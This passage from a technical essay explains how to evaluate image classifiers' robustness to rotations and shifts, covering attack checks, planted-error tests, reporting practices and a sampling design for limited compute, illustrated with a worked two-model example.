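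Their checklist has about thirty headings, and they describe it as neither necessary nor sufficient. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the main items one by one. On reusing the training attack, it answers, "We use different evaluation criteria to evaluate all models." Its other answers list a varied set of attacks, including random search. Still, readers need to see a model's scores under both the reused attack and a different one to tell how much the reused attack inflates the score.

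Some of the checks work the same way for rotations as for pixel noise. One is to double the attack's budget and see whether it finds more errors. Going from 10 to 20 draws lowers model B's score from 84.6% to 79.1%, which shows that ten draws were too few. An attack can pass this check without having converged, though, if the score levels off at that budget and falls again at larger ones.

Random search is far more useful when the perturbation has few parameters. Carlini and colleagues list it among the special-case checks and suggest at least 10,000 draws per image. For pixel noise, such draws seldom find a failure. With three parameters, 10,000 uniform draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure if failures fill 0.03% of the parameter space, so random search belongs among the main attacks.

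Carlini and colleagues take a gradient-free attack beating a gradient attack as a sign of gradient masking, but this check can mislead a tester who applies it to rotations. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, ten random draws beat gradient ascent even on networks with no robustness training. The comparison does show that the gradient attack is weak, but the cause is probably the many low peaks in the loss rather than gradient masking. Ordinary networks have these peaks too.

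The other check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. For pixel noise, this should bring accuracy down to zero, because an unlimited attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. The check doesn't carry over to rotation, since a rotated cat is still a cat and a good network could classify it correctly at every angle. Testers can instead reduce contrast to zero or shift the whole picture out of the frame. Either change leaves a blank image, on which accuracy should be no better than guessing.

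AutoAttack, the collection of attacks by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, removes most of the tuning needed to test robustness to pixel noise. Using several different attacks can greatly change the measured accuracy. On one published defence, the original PGD evaluation gave 32.3% accuracy, while two attacks from the collection gave 8.2% and 0.7%. AutoAttack can't test robustness to rotation, because it changes pixels independently, so the images it produces are not rotations. Testers can still follow its approach of running a fixed set of different searches on every network. For three parameters, the set could be a grid, random draws and a local search from the settings with the highest loss.

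No fixed set of attacks will suit every defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose own evaluations had already tried to adapt the attack. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adapting an attack to a defence cannot be automated. A rotation attack on a classifier that estimates an image's rotation and undoes it before assigning a label has to search through both steps, because the worst angles may be those at which the estimate is wrong.

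### Checks on the attack

A gradient attack often shows signs of failing while it runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six such signs, which a program can check automatically. They state that the method works for any attack that follows gradients, whatever the perturbation set, and they also try it on malware detectors and a speech system. For rotations and shifts, five of the six carry over, some with changes:

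| Sign | What triggers it | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Rotation that moves pixels to the nearest grid position triggers it, because a tiny change of angle usually leaves the image as it was |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Needs a new definition of "close", in degrees and pixels |
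| Silent success | The attack passes through an error but returns a later point that the network gets right | Works unchanged |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Works unchanged |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the substitute model that the attack used, but not the real one | Also reveals a mismatch between the attack's interpolation and the deployed system's |
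| Unconstrained failure | The attack finds no error even without a limit | Doesn't carry over, because a full circle of rotations may contain no error |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries can succeed silently in this way. Silent success is a particular risk for gradient ascent on an angle, where one step can carry the search across a narrow failing region. Pintor and colleagues also warn that an attack may show none of these signs and still be weaker than another one. Random draws and grids have no gradients and no path, so the signs don't apply to them, and readers have to judge convergence from the budget curve.

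Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a network that is certain to contain errors. For each image, they draw some random perturbations well inside the allowed limit and others exactly on it. They then replace only the network's last layer with one trained to separate the two groups perfectly. The perturbations on the limit now count as errors, so an adequate attack must find one. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. They also run a random search with about as many evaluations as the attack. If the search succeeds nearly as often, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is adequate.

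The published evaluations of eleven out of thirteen defences failed this test. In one case, the attack found the planted errors on only 4% of images. The code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After this was fixed and the number of steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found all of the planted errors, and the accuracy of the real defence fell from 60.2% to at most 1%.

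The other two evaluations were flawed but passed the planted test. In one, the attack moved away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted test could not reveal this because its networks always predict the right label before the attack. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy.

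All thirteen defences concern pixel noise, where planted errors can be hard to hit because random perturbations of 3,072 values are very unlikely to land close to them. With three parameters, a new last layer that misclassifies one setting will probably misclassify a sizeable part of the range, so ten random draws may find an error. A tester would therefore need to train the new layer on many correctly labelled settings close to the planted one, then use a fine grid to measure what share of settings still fail.

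### No common benchmark

Worst-case robustness to rotations, shifts or colour changes doesn't seem to have a standard public benchmark. *PRBench*, which describes itself as the first benchmark for accuracy under random perturbations, uses pixel noise. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks networks mostly by their accuracy when AutoAttack changes the pixels. ImageNet-UA covers optimised fog, snow and warping, and ImageNet-V+ is a fixed set of images from difficult viewpoints.

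*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports the first test of the standard networks from an annual formal verification competition against changes of camera position and angle, one parameter at a time. It specifies the black padding, the error tolerance and the limit of 5,000 rounds of splitting the parameter range. For a camera roll of up to 5 degrees, it verified 61% of MNIST cases, 69% of CIFAR-10 cases and none of the traffic-sign cases. The paper takes the last result as a sign that the traffic-sign networks lack robustness, but its table also lists 178 timeouts for them, which leave those cases undecided.

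Without a shared benchmark, two papers on robustness to rotation will usually use different rotation ranges, border handling and attacks, so their scores are not comparable unless both report these choices.

### A minimal report

The items below take up less than half a page in a paper. Each one exposes a particular error.

| What to report | The error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The range of each parameter and the distribution of the draws | A score that is high because the range is narrow or most draws lie near the unchanged image |
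| Interpolation, border fill and the order of the changes | A network that has learned the border used in training |
| The attack and budget in training, and the attacks and budgets in testing | Matched evaluation |
| Clean accuracy, and which images the percentages count | A high score among a small group of correctly classified images |
| Accuracy at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 draws | An attack that has not converged |
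| Accuracy under a reference attack of a different kind | A plateau caused by errors that the first attack can't reach |
| Accuracy when an image must survive every attack | Errors that are spread across attacks, so that no single score shows them all |
| The number of training runs, attack seeds and test images, with the spread across each | A lucky run, or a difference smaller than chance |

Papers should report an attack's budget as the number of passes through the network. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* plots the share of cases that survive against the time allowed for the attack, from 0.1 to 5 seconds, once for rotations of up to 15 degrees and once for rotation combined with contrast. Few papers provide a budget curve with a fixed and clearly stated range, as this one does. But five seconds on a faster processor allows a stronger attack,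 so a reader with different hardware can't reproduce the horizontal axis.

The experiments with black and mirrored corners showed that the border can change the result by almost 20 points. *HAPS* (2026), which tests measures of similarity between images of stained tissue, removes the problem by cropping each image after the transformation so that no padding remains. Someone testing a classifier can do the same if the original image is large enough to supply the missing corners.

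When an evaluation uses several attacks, Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. This gives a single accuracy for comparing two networks when each does better against a different attack.

A paper should report three sources of variation separately. Redrawing the random perturbations changes a worst-of-10 score on 1,000 images by about 0.6 points. Choosing different test images changes it by more than a point. Retraining with a new random seed can change it by much more, especially if some runs suffer catastrophic overfitting. An average over five runs can hide one collapsed network, so a paper should also report the lowest score.

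### The two models again

The two models A and B from the earlier example can serve as a specimen. Suppose that both were trained with worst-of-10 on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, with uniform draws, bilinear interpolation and black borders, and that each gets 95% of unchanged images right. Suppose too that the 775-point grid finds every failure with a share of 0.02 or more. A failure with a share of 0.005 is a box about 10 degrees wide and one pixel wide in each direction of shift, at a random place in the range, and the grid misses 62% of those. The expected report on 1,000 test images would read:

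| | Passes per image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| One random draw | 1 | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Ten draws (the training attack) | 10 | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| 100 draws | 100 | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 60.0% | 50.1% |
| Grid | 775 | 63.1% | 56.2% |
| Correct under all 1,000 draws and the grid | 1,775 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrong on at most 1% of draws | 1,000 | 65% | 60% |

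A paper that reported only the third row would recommend model B, although model A is ahead in the rows below it. The grid is the weaker of the two strong attacks here because the remaining regions of failure are small enough to fit between the shift values it tests. A tester can't know that in advance, which is a reason to run both.

The abstract can then make the short claim that model B has at most 50% robust accuracy, with a standard error of 1.6 points from the choice of images, and is right on all ten random draws for 84.6% of images.

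### A design for a limited budget

The strong test takes 1,775 forward passes per image, or about 18 million on the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, while worst-of-10 takes 100,000. Worst-of-10 training for as long as Yang and colleagues trained takes about 56 million passes, so the full strong test would add about a third to that. This is practical for one small network, but less so for a comparison of 50 networks on larger images.

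It is cheaper to run the training attack on every test image and the strong attack on a random sample of the images that survive. Let $s$ be the share of the $n$ test images that survive the weak attack, and $f$ the share of the $m$ sampled survivors that also survive the strong one. The estimated accuracy under both attacks is $s\times f$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 f(1-f)}{m}+\frac{f^2 s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

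With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=1{,}000$, the expected result is 60.0% with a standard error of 1.0 points for model A, and 50.0% with a standard error of 1.3 points for model B. That is easily precise enough to rank A above B. It takes about 1.9 million passes per network, roughly a tenth of the full strong test and 3% of the training. Running the strong attack on 1,000 images chosen from the whole test set would give a larger standard error, about 1.6 points, because it would use some of its passes on images that ten draws can already break.

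A smaller sample of 100 survivors can still expose a badly inflated score. The standard error for model B is then 4.2 points, so a tester would notice that 84.6% is far too high. But the 10-point difference between the two models would be only about twice its standard error. If the strong attack broke none of the 100 survivors, up to 3% of all survivors could still be vulnerable at 95% confidence, so the weak score could be about 2.5 points too high. Carlini and colleagues suggest a check of this size for random search, with a few hundred thousand draws on about a hundred images.

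The sample should be random, with a published seed. Rice and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images, which gives the same estimate on average only if the file order is unrelated to how difficult the images are. To compare several networks, a tester can shuffle the test set once and take each network's first 1,000 survivors in that order, so that the samples overlap as much as possible.

The standard error accounts only for the choice of images, and the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The saved compute can be used to repeat training. Testing five training runs of the same method this way takes about 9 million passes, half as many as a full strong test of one run.

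Researchers should run the strong attack on a sample of inputs for every candidate network, including those they compare while choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty. If they pick the candidate with the best worst-of-10 score and run the strong attack only on that one, the final number will be sound, but they may have discarded a more robust candidate.
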